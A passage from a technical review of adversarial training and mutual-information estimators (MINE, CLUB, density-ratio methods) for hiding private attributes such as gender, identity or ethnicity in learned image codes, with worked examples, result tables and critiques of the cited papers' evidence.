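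A harder test used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object in 20 broad classes of five. The encoder had to reveal the broad class, such as "fish", and hide the fine one, such as "trout". Roy and Boddeti gave the ideal outcome as 100% accuracy on the broad class and 1% for the attacker. No code can achieve both, because an attacker who knows the broad class can pick one of its five members and be right a fifth of the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of an attacker who does only this, using the task classifier's predictions.

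| Encoder's goal | Broad class | Attacker on fine class | Guessing among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 72.0% | 30.7% | 14.4% |
| Maximise error | 71.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Maximise entropy | 71.2% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Maximise entropy | 67.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| Maximise entropy | 60.0% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| Maximise error | 24.7% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

Roy and Boddeti concluded that maximising entropy does much better here. Its advantage is in the middle of the range, while maximising error did slightly better on both counts near full task accuracy. At about 65% task accuracy, the attacker's predictions of the fine class were less certain after maximising entropy, with an average entropy of 4.7 bits, compared with 3.6 bits after maximising error.

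Those middle results are also the least believable. At 60% task accuracy, the trained attacker scored 3.8%, but it could have scored 12% by reading the broad class from the code and guessing a fine class within it. By Fano's inequality, a code that allows 60% accuracy among 20 equally common classes holds at least 1.65 bits about the broad class, and so at least as much about the fine class that determines it. The attacker missed nearly all of this, so its low score reflects its own weakness more than the code's privacy. The same happened on the simpler CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell living things from objects. At 92% task accuracy, guessing would name the exact class at least 18% of the time, but the attacker did so only 12% of the time.

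Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, make this comparison explicit by reporting a "label-only floor", the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the task label. Their system sends image features over a noisy channel, and they retrained older methods on the same network for comparison. On celebrity photographs, with smiling as the task and gender private, the floor was 58.0%. Going by the differences they report, the maximum-entropy method reached 85.2% accuracy on the task and held the attacker to 57.0% accuracy, but a network with no privacy training did about as well, at 85.1% and 56.9%. A method that maximises the adversary's error by reversing its gradient did worse than no protection, leaving the attacker at 70.6%.

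Their own system shows that an attack can underperform even when a minimum expected accuracy is known. An attacker who saw only the task predictions identified gender 57.4% of the time, while one who had the whole protected code managed 54.8%. The code is enough to compute the task predictions, so the second attacker should have done at least as well.

### Hiding a patient's identity in brain scans

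*Privacy-Net* (Kim, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training to let a hospital send brain scans to an outside server without revealing whose they are. The hospital runs the encoder, which turns each scan into a distorted volume of the same size. The server divides the volume into five types of tissue and fluid and returns the resulting map.

Identity is an awkward private attribute here because new patients keep arriving and each has only a few scans. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the adversary two encoded scans and had it predict whether they came from the same patient. The adversary minimises its cross-entropy, and the encoder minimises the segmentation error minus λ times the adversary's loss. When they instead used a conventional adversary with one output per patient, the encoded scans were easier to match to patients.

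They derived the lower bound given above, with S as the answer to the same-patient question and Z as the pair of encoded scans. They also argued that the method avoids the always-wrong adversary, because inverting its answers leaves the mutual information unchanged. This is true, but the encoder's step uses the adversary's loss, which inversion changes a great deal, so the argument holds only if the adversary stays close to optimal.

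The experiments used 773 scans of 350 people, most of them with Parkinson's disease, and tested on people who were not in the training data. In half the test pairs, both images came from the same patient, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and reference regions, with 1 meaning perfect overlap.

| λ | Training adversary | Newly trained attacker | Dice score |
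|---|---|---|---|
| no encoding | – | 95.3% | 0.848 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 59.8% | 0.812 |
| 10 | 52.3% | 57.7% | 0.771 |
| 100 | 51.6% | 51.3% | 0.684 |

At λ = 1 the adversary used in training performed close to chance, but an attacker trained afterwards did noticeably better. Kim and colleagues also searched for other scans of the same patient and scored the ranking with mean average precision, which is 1 if those scans always come first. The score fell from 0.850 on raw scans to 0.189 on encoded ones.

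The tissue maps undo much of this protection. When Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the maps that the server returns, the score at λ = 1 was 0.826, nearly as high as on raw scans, because the shape of a brain identifies the person. They treat this as a weakness of the unprotected output and propose sending the scan as small blocks in random order, which lowered the score to 0.632. But the server computes the map from the encoded scan alone, so by the data-processing inequality, the encoded scan must contain at least as much information about identity as the map does. The search that scored 0.189 therefore missed most of that information. No encoder could have hidden identity completely while still allowing the server to outline the brain accurately.

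### A penalty computed from labels, and pruning

Tartaglione replaced the adversary's loss with an estimate of mutual information that inversion cannot fool. For each batch, one averages the adversary's output probabilities over the images that share a true label. Weighted by how common each label is, these averages form a table p(ŝ,s) of predicted against true values, and the penalty is the mutual information of that table:

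Σ p(ŝ,s) log₂ [p(ŝ,s) / (p(ŝ) p(s))]

If an adversary always misclassifies two groups of equal size, all the weight is off the diagonal. The penalty is then 1 bit, its maximum, the same as when the adversary is always right.

Apart from sampling error, this penalty is also a lower bound on the leakage, because a guess drawn from the adversary's probabilities is a processed version of the code. For the code that leaks 0.28 bits, an adversary that correctly assigns 80% probability to the likelier group gives a penalty of only 0.10 bits. The penalty reaches 0.28 bits if the adversary assigns 100% to the likelier group. It is zero if the adversary ignores the code, so a weak adversary can make leakage look small here too.

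On celebrity photographs with gender as the private attribute, the adversary's accuracy fell from 84% to 55% when the task was to recognise blond hair, with no loss of task accuracy. When the task was to recognise heavy makeup, the adversary's accuracy fell from 93% to 52%, but task accuracy also fell, from 91% to 83%, because makeup and gender are closely related.

*CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, including Tartaglione, 2026) combines the penalty with pruning, which permanently removes parts of a network. It attaches a linear classifier for the private attribute to every block of layers. As before, training alternates between the classifiers, which learn to predict the attribute, and the rest of the network, which minimises the task loss plus γ times the sum of the penalties. The method then removes a share of each layer's channels, those with the smallest average weights, and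 retrains the network briefly. It repeats this for different shares and discards any network whose last private classifier scores above a limit, which is 65% for two-valued attributes. Of the remaining networks, it keeps the one that does the task best.

| Images and task | Task accuracy | Private classifier | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, blond hair | 91.8% → 90.3% | 87.6% → 62.7% | 60% |
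| Faces, heavy makeup | 77.7% → 73.1% | 80.3% → 64.4% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, type of image corruption private | 84.2% → 81.4% | 62.9% → 13.3% | 10% |
| Birds, background private | 88.8% → 86.6% | 89.0% → 64.6% | 20% |

Magliolo and colleagues balanced the datasets so that the private attribute did not predict the task, but the ordinary networks still encoded it. The penalty seems to account for most of its removal. Before any pruning, the private classifier's accuracy on validation images had already dropped to about 61% for blond hair and 14.6% for the corrupted pictures. Pruning makes the network smaller, but very heavy pruning on the faces let the private classifier recover some accuracy. The evidence for privacy is thin because all these figures come from linear classifiers that took part in training. A nonlinear attacker could find information that these classifiers miss, and attackers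 trained afterward have often succeeded against adversarially trained codes.

### What a second code could keep

All these systems release one code and discard the rest of the information in the image. Training does not reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help the task, and penalises it for keeping information that helps the adversary, even when that information would also help the task, as the makeup result shows. An owner may want this for a permanent release, and Roy and Boddeti set out to obscure the attribute permanently. But the public code is not enough for an owner who later needs the original picture or wants to let a trusted party verify identity.

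In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018), the encoder removes the attribute from the code, but the decoder receives the attribute as a separate input and can still rebuild the data. A label is enough for this input if the attribute is one of a few known categories. A stranger's identity has no such label, so the system has to learn a private code from the image.

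The two correlated bits from the privacy funnel show how much such a code can recover. The balanced public code leaked nothing about S, and its recipient could guess T correctly only 60% of the time. If the owner also keeps a private code containing only S, the owner can recover both bits exactly, because a public code of "0" or "1" gives T directly and a blank means that T equals S. The public code holds 0.469 bits about the image and the private code holds 1 bit, for the full total of 1.469 bits. The mutual information between the two codes is zero.

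*TraceDiffusion* (2026) is an image generator with separate encoders for identity and for other attributes. In a small trial, it changed the apparent ethnicity of celebrity faces while aiming to preserve their identity, and a vision-language model classified 31 of 40 edits as the intended ethnicity. In its experiments, removing identity from the attribute code was easier than removing attributes from the identity code, because people who look alike tend to share attributes. Storing a private code carries a risk of theft that deleting it avoids.

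## Estimating and reducing the mutual information between two codes, from 2018

Designs with two codes are trained to make I(Zs;Zt) small, which limits leakage as long as the private code determines the private attribute. This requires a new estimate of I(Zs;Zt) after every encoder update, and a gradient that shows how to change the encoder to lower it.

For two codes, mutual information is

I(Zs;Zt) = average over true pairs of log₂ [p(zs,zt) / (p(zs) p(zt))]

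where a true pair is the private code and the public code of one image. The ratio compares how often two codes occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent.

If the private code has 8 numbers and the public code has 64, a table of their joint probabilities with just ten intervals per number would have 10⁷² cells, almost all of them empty for any dataset. A training adversary avoids this problem because it predicts a label with a few possible values, but here both codes are lists of continuous numbers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, point out that older estimators, which count samples in bins or measure distances to nearest neighbours, become unreliable as the number of coordinates grows. The gradients of these estimators are also hard to calculate.

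Newer methods learn the ratio from examples. The private code of one image is independent of the public code of another image chosen at random. These shuffled pairs are easy to make, and a network can learn how they differ from true pairs, in which both codes come from the same image.

### MINE, a lower bound

In 2018 Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced an estimator called MINE. It trains a "statistics network", T, that gives every pair of codes a score. Whatever the scores are, a formula of Donsker and Varadhan's from 1983 guarantees that

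I(Zs;Zt) ≥ average over true pairs of T − log₂ (average over shuffled pairs of 2^T)

The right side rises when T scores true pairs highly and falls when T scores shuffled pairs highly. The best possible T is the logarithm of the ratio in the definition, which makes the two sides equal.

For example, suppose each code is a single bit, 0 and 1 are equally common, and the two codes agree in 80% of images. As in the earlier example of two groups and two code values, the codes share 0.28 bits. Shuffled pairs agree only half the time, so agreement is 1.6 times as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones, and disagreement is 0.4 times as common. The best scores are log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 for a pair that agrees and log₂ 0.4 = −1.32 for one that does not. The first average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28. The second average is (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the bound equals the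 mutual information of 0.28 bits.

Training works on small batches of images. For each batch, the program encodes the images, scores the true pairs, shuffles one of the two codes within the batch, scores the new pairs, and changes T in the direction that raises the right side. The gradient from a small batch is slightly biased because the formula takes the logarithm of an average. Belghazi and colleagues reduced the bias by replacing part of the batch's gradient with a running average over recent batches.

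MINE was tested on Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information is known. With one coordinate per variable, its estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true values. With 20 coordinates, they were clearly better than those of a nearest-neighbour method. In another test, one variable was a linear function, the cube or the sine of the other, plus noise. The estimates depended on the amount of noise but not on which function related the variables, as they should.

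### Why the direction of the bound matters

A lower bound suits a designer who wants more information in a code. If training raises MINE's estimate to 3 bits, the true mutual information is at least 3 bits, apart from sampling error. The encoder and the statistics network are also both trained to raise the bound.

A low estimate doesn't guarantee that the two codes share little information, and the same problem arises with a weak training adversary. If the network T gives every pair the same score, the estimate is zero even when the codes are identical. Training is also adversarial, because the encoder is trained to lower the estimate while T is trained to raise it.

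By contrast, if an upper bound on the mutual information falls to 0.01 bits, the codes share at most 0.01 bits. A loose upper bound makes the encoder remove more information than it needs to, which reduces utility, but it does not make a leaky pair of codes look safe.

### Classifying true and shuffled pairs

Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, wanted an encoder whose code holds as much as possible about the image. They did not need to know how many bits that was, so they replaced MINE's formula with one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let D be the probability that a classifier gives to a pair being true, computed from the score as 1/(1 + e^(−T)). Training maximises

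average over true pairs of log₂ D + average over shuffled pairs of log₂ (1 − D)

This is the cross-entropy loss of a two-way classifier with its sign reversed. With the best classifier it equals 2J − 2, where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between true and shuffled pairs. J is zero when the codes are independent and never exceeds 1 bit, so it can't be used as the number of bits that two codes share. For the one-bit codes in the example, J is 0.07 and the mutual information is 0.28. Hjelm and colleagues found that training with this formula was more stable than with MINE's and needed far fewer shuffled pairs.

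The same classifier can also give an answer in bits, through what is known as the density-ratio method. If a classifier has seen equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs, its best possible output is

D = p(zs,zt) / [p(zs,zt) + p(zs) p(zt)]

so D/(1 − D) is exactly the ratio in the definition of mutual information. One trains the classifier, then averages log₂ [D/(1 − D)] over true pairs. For the one-bit codes, the best D is 0.62 when the codes agree and 0.29 when they do not. The odds are 1.6 and 0.4, and the average comes to 0.28 bits again.

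With an imperfect classifier, this estimate can be too high or too low. An overconfident classifier that outputs 90% for agreement and 10% for disagreement gives an estimate of 1.90 bits, although two one-bit codes cannot share more than 1 bit. A classifier that always outputs 50% gives an estimate of zero. A system that sends images over a noisy channel uses this method to separate its private and public codes.

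### Shared and exclusive codes from pairs of images

In *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation*, Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner (2019) used a classifier of this kind to separate two codes without labels. They trained on pairs of images that have something in common. In their main test, both images in a pair show the same handwritten digit, but one has a coloured background and the other has a coloured digit, with each colour drawn at random from 12. The shared code should record which digit it is, and the exclusive code should record the colour.

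Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder learns a shared code of 64 numbers by maximising the Jensen–Shannon estimate between each image and the shared code of the other image in the pair. The colour of one image gives no information about the other image, so storing it in the shared code does not raise the estimate. An extra penalty makes the two shared codes of a pair more similar.

In the second stage, the shared code stays fixed and another encoder learns an exclusive code of 8 numbers. The two codes together should hold as much information about the image as possible, but that objective alone would allow the exclusive code to repeat the numeral. Sanchez and colleagues therefore also wanted to minimise the mutual information between the codes, but the statistics networks that had worked for maximising it failed to converge. They replaced them with a discriminator that learns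 to distinguish true pairs of codes from shuffled ones, while the exclusive encoder learns to make its true pairs look shuffled. With the labels swapped, the discriminator's objective is the same formula as the Jensen–Shannon estimate, so the improvement must come from how they set up the training rather than from a better measure of dependence.

They then trained new classifiers, with two small hidden layers, to read the colour and the numeral from each finished code.

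| Code | Colour | Numeral |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Shared, image with coloured background | 8.2% | 94.5% |
| Exclusive, image with coloured background | 100.0% | 13.2% |
| Shared, image with coloured digit | 8.8% | 94.3% |
| Exclusive, image with coloured digit | 99.9% | 13.8% |

An older method, which separates the codes by generating images from them, did much worse. On images with coloured backgrounds, its shared code revealed the colour 99.6% of the time and its exclusive code revealed the numeral 71.6% of the time.

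The discriminator accounts for only half of this result. Without it, the numeral could be predicted from the exclusive code more accurately than by guessing. The swap in the first stage kept colour out of the shared code. When Sanchez and colleagues instead paired each image with its own shared code, a classifier could identify the background colour from that code 99.99% of the time. When the discriminator's weight in the objective went above 0.025, the exclusive code began to lose information about colour.

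Separation was much less clean on real handwriting. Each pair contained two words written by the same person, one of 50 writers, so the shared code should identify the writer and the exclusive code should identify the word. The shared code identified the writer 61.6% of the time, but it also identified the word 9.9% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. The exclusive code identified the word 20.9% of the time and the writer 10.8% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing the writer.

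Many papers in this line of work call the exclusive code "private", meaning that it is specific to one view of a thing, such as one photograph or caption, not that it is sensitive. Sensitive information can be in the shared code instead. Two photographs of the same person have the person's identity in common, so the shared code would hold identity, while the "private" code would hold expression and lighting. A designer who wanted to protect identity would have to withhold the shared code.

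### CLUB, an upper bound

Cheng and colleagues looked for an estimator whose errors would be on the safe side when minimising. Their contrastive log-ratio upper bound, CLUB, uses the conditional probability p(zt|zs), which is how likely a public code is given a private one:

CLUB = average over true pairs of log₂ p(zt|zs) − average over shuffled pairs of log₂ p(zt|zs)

CLUB is positive if the private code helps to predict the public code, because true pairs then have higher conditional probabilities on average than shuffled ones. If the private code doesn't help, the two averages are equal and CLUB is zero.

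CLUB is never lower than the mutual information. Both have the same first term, but mutual information subtracts the average of log₂ p(zt). For any public code, p(zt) is the average of p(zt|zs) over all private codes, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so CLUB subtracts the same amount or less. The two quantities are equal only when the codes are independent. For the one-bit codes, CLUB gives 0.60 bits, about twice the true value of 0.28 bits.

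Gaussian variables show how loose the bound can be. Let each code be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The true value is

I(Zs;Zt) = −½ log₂ (1 − ρ²)

Given zs, the public code has mean ρzs and variance 1 − ρ². The logarithm of its density is therefore a constant minus (zt − ρzs)² / [2(1 − ρ²)], in natural units. The squared gap averages 1 − ρ² over true pairs and 1 + ρ² over shuffled pairs. Subtracting one from the other leaves

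CLUB = ρ² / (1 − ρ²) natural units

which one divides by 0.693 to get bits.

| Correlation | True value | CLUB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0073 bits | 0.0146 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 6.15 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 71.1 bits |

CLUB measures strong dependence poorly. It is five times the true mutual information at a correlation of 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. As the correlation approaches zero, the ratio falls to about two, and both quantities reach zero together. CLUB is therefore adequate for minimisation, because an encoder that drives it to zero also drives the mutual information to zero.

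### CLUB with a learned model

The guarantee assumes that p(zt|zs) is known. This assumption is reasonable when one variable is the image and the other is a code to which the encoder adds noise from a known distribution. It fails for two codes of the same image, because their relationship depends on the photographs and on what the encoder has learned.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the unknown probability with a network, q(zt|zs), that learns to predict the public code from the private one. In each round of training, the program encodes a batch of images and updates q to assign the true pairs higher probability. It then computes CLUB with q in place of p and updates the encoder to lower the result. This changes the relationship between the codes, so q must be updated again in the next round. A version that needs less computation compares each true pair with one random shuffled pair instead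 of every possible one, which gives the same result on average but with more noise.

With a learned model, CLUB is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The error is

CLUB with q − I(Zs;Zt) = D(shuffled pairs ‖ q) − D(true pairs ‖ q)

where each D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution of pairs to the one that q implies. The estimate is too low whenever q fits the shuffled pairs better than the true ones. It can fall short by at most D(true pairs ‖ q), so a good model keeps the shortfall small. But nobody can calculate this divergence for real codes without knowing the true conditional probability, which is what q was supposed to replace.

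The next table gives the MINE and CLUB estimates for the one-bit codes, which share 0.28 bits in every row. The model assigns a probability to the codes agreeing, and MINE's scores are the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to one half.

| Model's probability of agreement | MINE | CLUB |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 80% (correct) | 0.28 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 60% | 0.15 bits | 0.18 bits |
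| 50% | 0 | 0 |

CLUB drops below the true value once the model's probability is under about 66%. As with MINE, a model that has learned nothing gives an estimate of zero. CLUB can also fall below the true value with Gaussian codes. At a correlation of 0.9, a model that predicts the right mean but assumes a variance of 1 instead of 0.19 gives 1.17 bits, slightly less than the true 1.20. CLUB with a learned model so has some margin for error that MINE lacks, but it still depends on a second network staying accurate as the encoder changes.

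Cheng and colleagues compared estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information ranged from 2.9 to 14.4 bits. CLUB's estimates were mostly above the true value, and it had the lowest bias of the methods tested. Its bias would have been higher with the correct conditional probability. At a true value of 14.4 bits, CLUB would then give 49.6 bits, a far larger error than always estimating zero. The learned model must have been far from the correct one, and its error happened to cancel much of the bound's overestimate. Low bias in this test is therefore weak evidence that the learned version stays above the true value elsewhere.

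The CLUB paper's closest test to separating a private code from a public one used one code for an image's content and another for the dataset it came from. The model had to recognise digits on coloured backgrounds after training with labels only for plain ones. Accuracy was 59.9% without adaptation, 88.4% when MINE estimated the dependence between the codes, and 94.6% with the version of CLUB that needs less computation. Another upper bound, which assumes the code follows a standard normal distribution, reached only 76.4%, so being an upper bound is not enough for high accuracy. These figures measure digit recognition, not how much the content code still revealed about the dataset. CLUB has since become common in face encoders that separate identity from other attributes.

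### What samples can certify

Even a perfectly trained network has only a finite number of images to learn from. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method takes N sample pairs and returns a lower bound that is correct with at least 99% probability, whatever distribution the samples come from. On any distribution, with at least 96% probability, that method returns no more than

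2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

for N of at least 50. With a million images, the most it can certify is about 47 bits, even if the two codes share hundreds.

For the formula behind MINE, the limit is lower, about log₂ N, or 20 bits for a million samples and 6 bits for a batch of 64. The formula averages 2^T over shuffled pairs, and a single rare pair with a very high score can dominate that average. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N samples. A cautious estimate has to allow for such an unseen pair, so it cannot exceed about log₂ N. Belghazi and colleagues had published a theorem stating that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. The number needed grows exponentially with the largest score that T can give.

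A low estimate may therefore result from having too few samples, even when the codes share a lot of information. This matters little for an attribute such as gender, which can leak at most 1 bit, but more for two codes with dozens of numbers each, which can share far more information than could be confirmed from any sample.

A similar argument shows that the problem is worse for upper bounds. Suppose we draw M pairs of independent continuous codes and treat that list as the whole population. No private code occurs twice, so each one identifies its public partner exactly, and the codes share log₂ M bits. Yet a sample of a million pairs from the list would look like a million pairs of independent codes, provided that M is large enough for no pair to turn up twice. Because M can be arbitrarily large, no method that works for every distribution can guarantee a finite upper bound. Guaranteeing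 privacy therefore requires some assumption about the codes, such as that the encoder adds noise of a known size.

McAllester and Stratos suggested giving up the guarantee and estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, H(Zt) − H(Zt|Zs). One network learns to predict the public code without the private code and another with it, and the difference between their losses is the estimate. The estimate can be too high or too low, but it did better than the lower bounds in tests on artificial data with large mutual information.

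### Estimators and factorisation in 2026

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) tested the choice of estimator by changing only the estimator in a model that detects glaucoma from images of the retina. The image code was meant to be independent of the patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language. The paper's own estimator uses a dictionary of 64 learned vectors. For each image code, it gives every vector a weight, with larger weights for vectors closer to the code and a total of 1. Averaging the weights within each group of patients gives a small table of probabilities, from which the program calculates mutual information directly.

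| Estimator | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates | Detection score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 73.1 ± 1.2 |
| Dictionary | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

The gaps are differences between groups of patients, in percentage points, averaged over the four attributes. Elhabebe and colleagues concluded that the dictionary is more effective and stable at suppressing sensitive information, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Each row averages three training runs, and the ranges overlap on every measure. The gaps also describe only the fairness of the diagnoses. A model can treat two groups equally while its image code still reveals which group a patient belongs to, and the comparison did not include an attack on the code to test for this.

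They reject MINE because it is a lower bound, but the dictionary estimate is also a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Like Tartaglione's penalty, it measures a processed version of the code. The encoder could lower the estimate by moving racial information into differences that the 64 weights do not capture.

*Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, November 2026) avoids estimating the mutual information between the codes. Its system, FAnchor, splits the representations of an image and its caption into a shared code and a "private" one, which belongs to only the image or only the caption. FAnchor adds small networks on top of networks that others have already trained.

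For each example, the system averages the shared codes of the image and the caption into an "anchor". Training pulls both shared codes towards their anchor and pushes the anchors of different examples apart. To learn the private codes, the system first reconstructs each original representation as well as it can from the anchor alone, then uses the private code to add what is missing. Repeating the anchor's information in the private code would do little to improve the reconstruction, but nothing prevents it.

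Vo and colleagues proved that the shared code contains exactly the information common to the image and the caption. The proof assumes that smooth, reversible functions generate both from hidden factors, that the common factors are identical in the two, and that training finds the exact minimum of an idealised loss with infinitely many comparison examples. The experiments use a finite version of that loss. The theorem doesn't cover what the private code contains. Even a shared code that satisfies the theorem exactly can help someone guess a fact found only in the caption, if that fact is correlated with the common factors.

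A controlled test with computer-drawn objects shows the gap in the guarantee. Each object had one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. The captions named all three, but the images were grey, so only the captions contained colour. With more than 8 numbers, FAnchor's shared codes revealed shape and texture almost perfectly, and its private caption code always revealed colour. But with 64 numbers, simple linear classifiers could also read texture from the private caption codes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, while the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time with every older method and up to 46% of the time with FAnchor. By Fano's inequality, 46% accuracy means that the code holds at least 0.61 of the 3.32 bits about texture, and a stronger classifier might find more. Giving the anchor as an input to the network that produces the private code reduced the leak further.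 Larger codes generally leaked more.

On real video clips, with sound and picture as the two views, none of the methods separated the codes cleanly. Private codes that were more useful for recognising things that could only be heard, or only be seen, were also more useful for recognising things that could be both heard and seen. Some of this overlap comes from the events in the clips rather than the method. In one clip, the annotators marked the wind noise as audible only, but the picture shows leaves moving in the wind.

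## Training a private code and a public code together, by 2023

Making two codes independent protects nothing unless training also controls what each code contains. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck guided Privacy-Protective JSCC for Image Transmission*, used an objective that does both. Their system sends pictures over a radio channel on which a stranger may be listening, and its encoders minimise

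reconstruction error + α I(Zt;Zs) − β I(Zs;S)

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and those a decoder rebuilds from both codes. A system built for a single task could use the task loss instead. A larger α puts more weight on making the two codes independent, and a larger β on gathering the private attribute in the private code.

Sun and colleagues adapted the objective from *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Pan, Niu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on classification rather than privacy. Pan and colleagues wanted one code to hold everything in an image that helps predict its label and another code to hold everything else. Sun and colleagues used the private attribute as the label, so the code that a classifier would normally keep is the one to withhold, and the other becomes the public code.

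### Why the objective limits leakage

Someone who knows both S and the private code knows at least as much about the public code as someone who knows only S. In symbols,

I(Zt;S) ≤ I(Zt;Zs,S)

The right side is the sum of what the private code reveals about the public code and what S adds for someone who already has the private code:

I(Zt;Zs,S) = I(Zt;Zs) + I(Zt;S|Zs)

What S adds cannot exceed the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing the private code, so

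I(Zt;S) ≤ I(Zt;Zs) + H(S|Zs)

The α term in the objective lowers I(Zt;Zs). The β term raises I(Zs;S), which equals H(S) minus H(S|Zs). Since no encoder can change H(S), raising I(Zs;S) lowers H(S|Zs).

Training needs both terms. Suppose the private code is all zeros for every image. It shares no information with any public code, so I(Zt;Zs) is zero, but the public code may still contain the whole picture. The bound correctly gives no protection here, because H(S|Zs) equals H(S).

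For example, a private attribute with five equally common classes has an entropy of 2.32 bits. If the private code leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the class and the two codes share 0.1 bits, the public code leaks at most 0.4 bits. By Fano's inequality, that still allows an attacker to be right about 54% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This would happen if every public code made one class 54% likely and each of the other four about 11.6% likely.

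A private code that leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the class is reasonably good, because the best classifier could read the class from it with an accuracy between 85% and 96%. Limiting every possible attacker to 25% accuracy, five points above guessing, would require a leakage below 0.011 bits. For the bound to guarantee that, the private code would have to identify the class at least 99.5% of the time, even if the two codes were independent. The real leakage may be well below the bound, because a face that is ambiguous to the private encoder may be just as ambiguous to an attacker.

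The bound depends on two quantities, H(S|Zs) and I(Zt;Zs), and only the first is easy to check. Any classifier that predicts S from the private code has an average loss of at least H(S|Zs), so its loss on new images gives an upper bound on H(S|Zs), apart from sampling error. Samples alone cannot guarantee an upper bound on I(Zt;Zs), so a designer who quotes the overall bound is relying mostly on an estimate of the dependence between the codes.

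### Sending an image past an eavesdropper

A conventional transmitter compresses an image, encrypts the result and adds error-correcting bits. Joint source-channel coding, the "JSCC" in the title of Sun and colleagues' paper, replaces the compression and error correction with one neural network, which outputs numbers that go directly onto the channel. The receiver gets these numbers with random noise added, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. An eavesdropper gets the same numbers with different noise and tries to infer the private attribute.

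Earlier systems of this kind trained the encoder against a simulated eavesdropper until the private information was gone. This meant the legitimate receiver lost that information too and got a worse image. Sun and colleagues wanted the receiver to get all the information, so they needed to know which part of the transmission to protect.

The system has two separate encoders, one for the private code and one for the public code, and each receives the whole image. For small pictures of digits, each encoder has three fully connected layers. For faces, each has five convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. The decoder takes the two codes joined end to end.

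A classifier predicts the private attribute S from the private code Zs. Lowering its cross-entropy loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information I(Zs;S). A lower bound is suitable here because training should increase I(Zs;S).

A discriminator estimates I(Zt;Zs) by the density-ratio method. The public encoder learns to lower this estimate while the discriminator keeps learning to tell true pairs of codes from shuffled ones. (The printed losses for the classifier and the discriminator have the wrong sign. Anyone who minimised them as written would train both networks to give wrong answers, although the accompanying description has the intended direction.)

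No network in this stage predicts the private attribute S from the public code. Keeping S out of the public code depends on the private code capturing S and on the discriminator detecting any information the two codes still share.

### How the public code can end up empty

When Sun and colleagues trained both encoders at once, all the information went into the private code and the public code held almost nothing. The objective permits this outcome. Suppose an image shows a person from one of five equally common ethnic groups in one of eight equally common poses, and pose is independent of group. Encoding the group takes 2.32 bits and encoding the pose takes 3, for a total of 5.32. The decoder can rebuild the image perfectly in every row of this table.

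| Private code holds | Public code holds | I(Zt;Zs) | I(Zs;S) | Leakage I(Zt;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Group and pose | 0 | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| Group and pose | Group and pose | 5.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Group and pose | Nothing | 0 | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Group | Pose | 0 | 2.32 bits | 0 |

The objective penalises both designs that leak, but it gives an empty public code the same score as one that holds the pose, because it does not reward the public code for being useful on its own. Training may reach either one, and an encoder that must already learn about the image to classify it can easily encode the rest too, leaving the public code empty.

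Pan and colleagues' original objective does not have this problem. In the notation used here, they minimise

−I(Zs;S) − I(X;Zt,S) + I(Zt;Zs)

Pan and colleagues' decoder rebuilds the image from the public code and the label, without the private code. If the public code were empty, the decoder would have only the label, which gives the group (2.32 of the 5.32 bits) but not the pose, and the missing 3 bits would worsen the objective. Pan and colleagues explain that each code must hold a minimum amount of information before one removes the overlap between them. Sun and colleagues' decoder receives the private code instead of the label, so the public code no longer has to hold a minimum amount.

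Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017) point out in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data* that replacing the label with a code lets the decoder handle attribute values that were absent from the training data. A decoder that takes a label is limited to a fixed list of values, so it could not handle the identity of a person who isn't on the list.

### Training in two stages

The remedy also comes from Hadad and colleagues, who wanted to separate the market-wide part of a stock's movements from the rest and tested their method on images too. They expected that training both encoders together could leave all the information in the code for the label, so they first trained the encoder for that code as part of an ordinary classifier and then froze it. A classifier's code tends to leave out details that do not help predict the label. The other encoder then has to supply those details for the decoder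 to rebuild the image.

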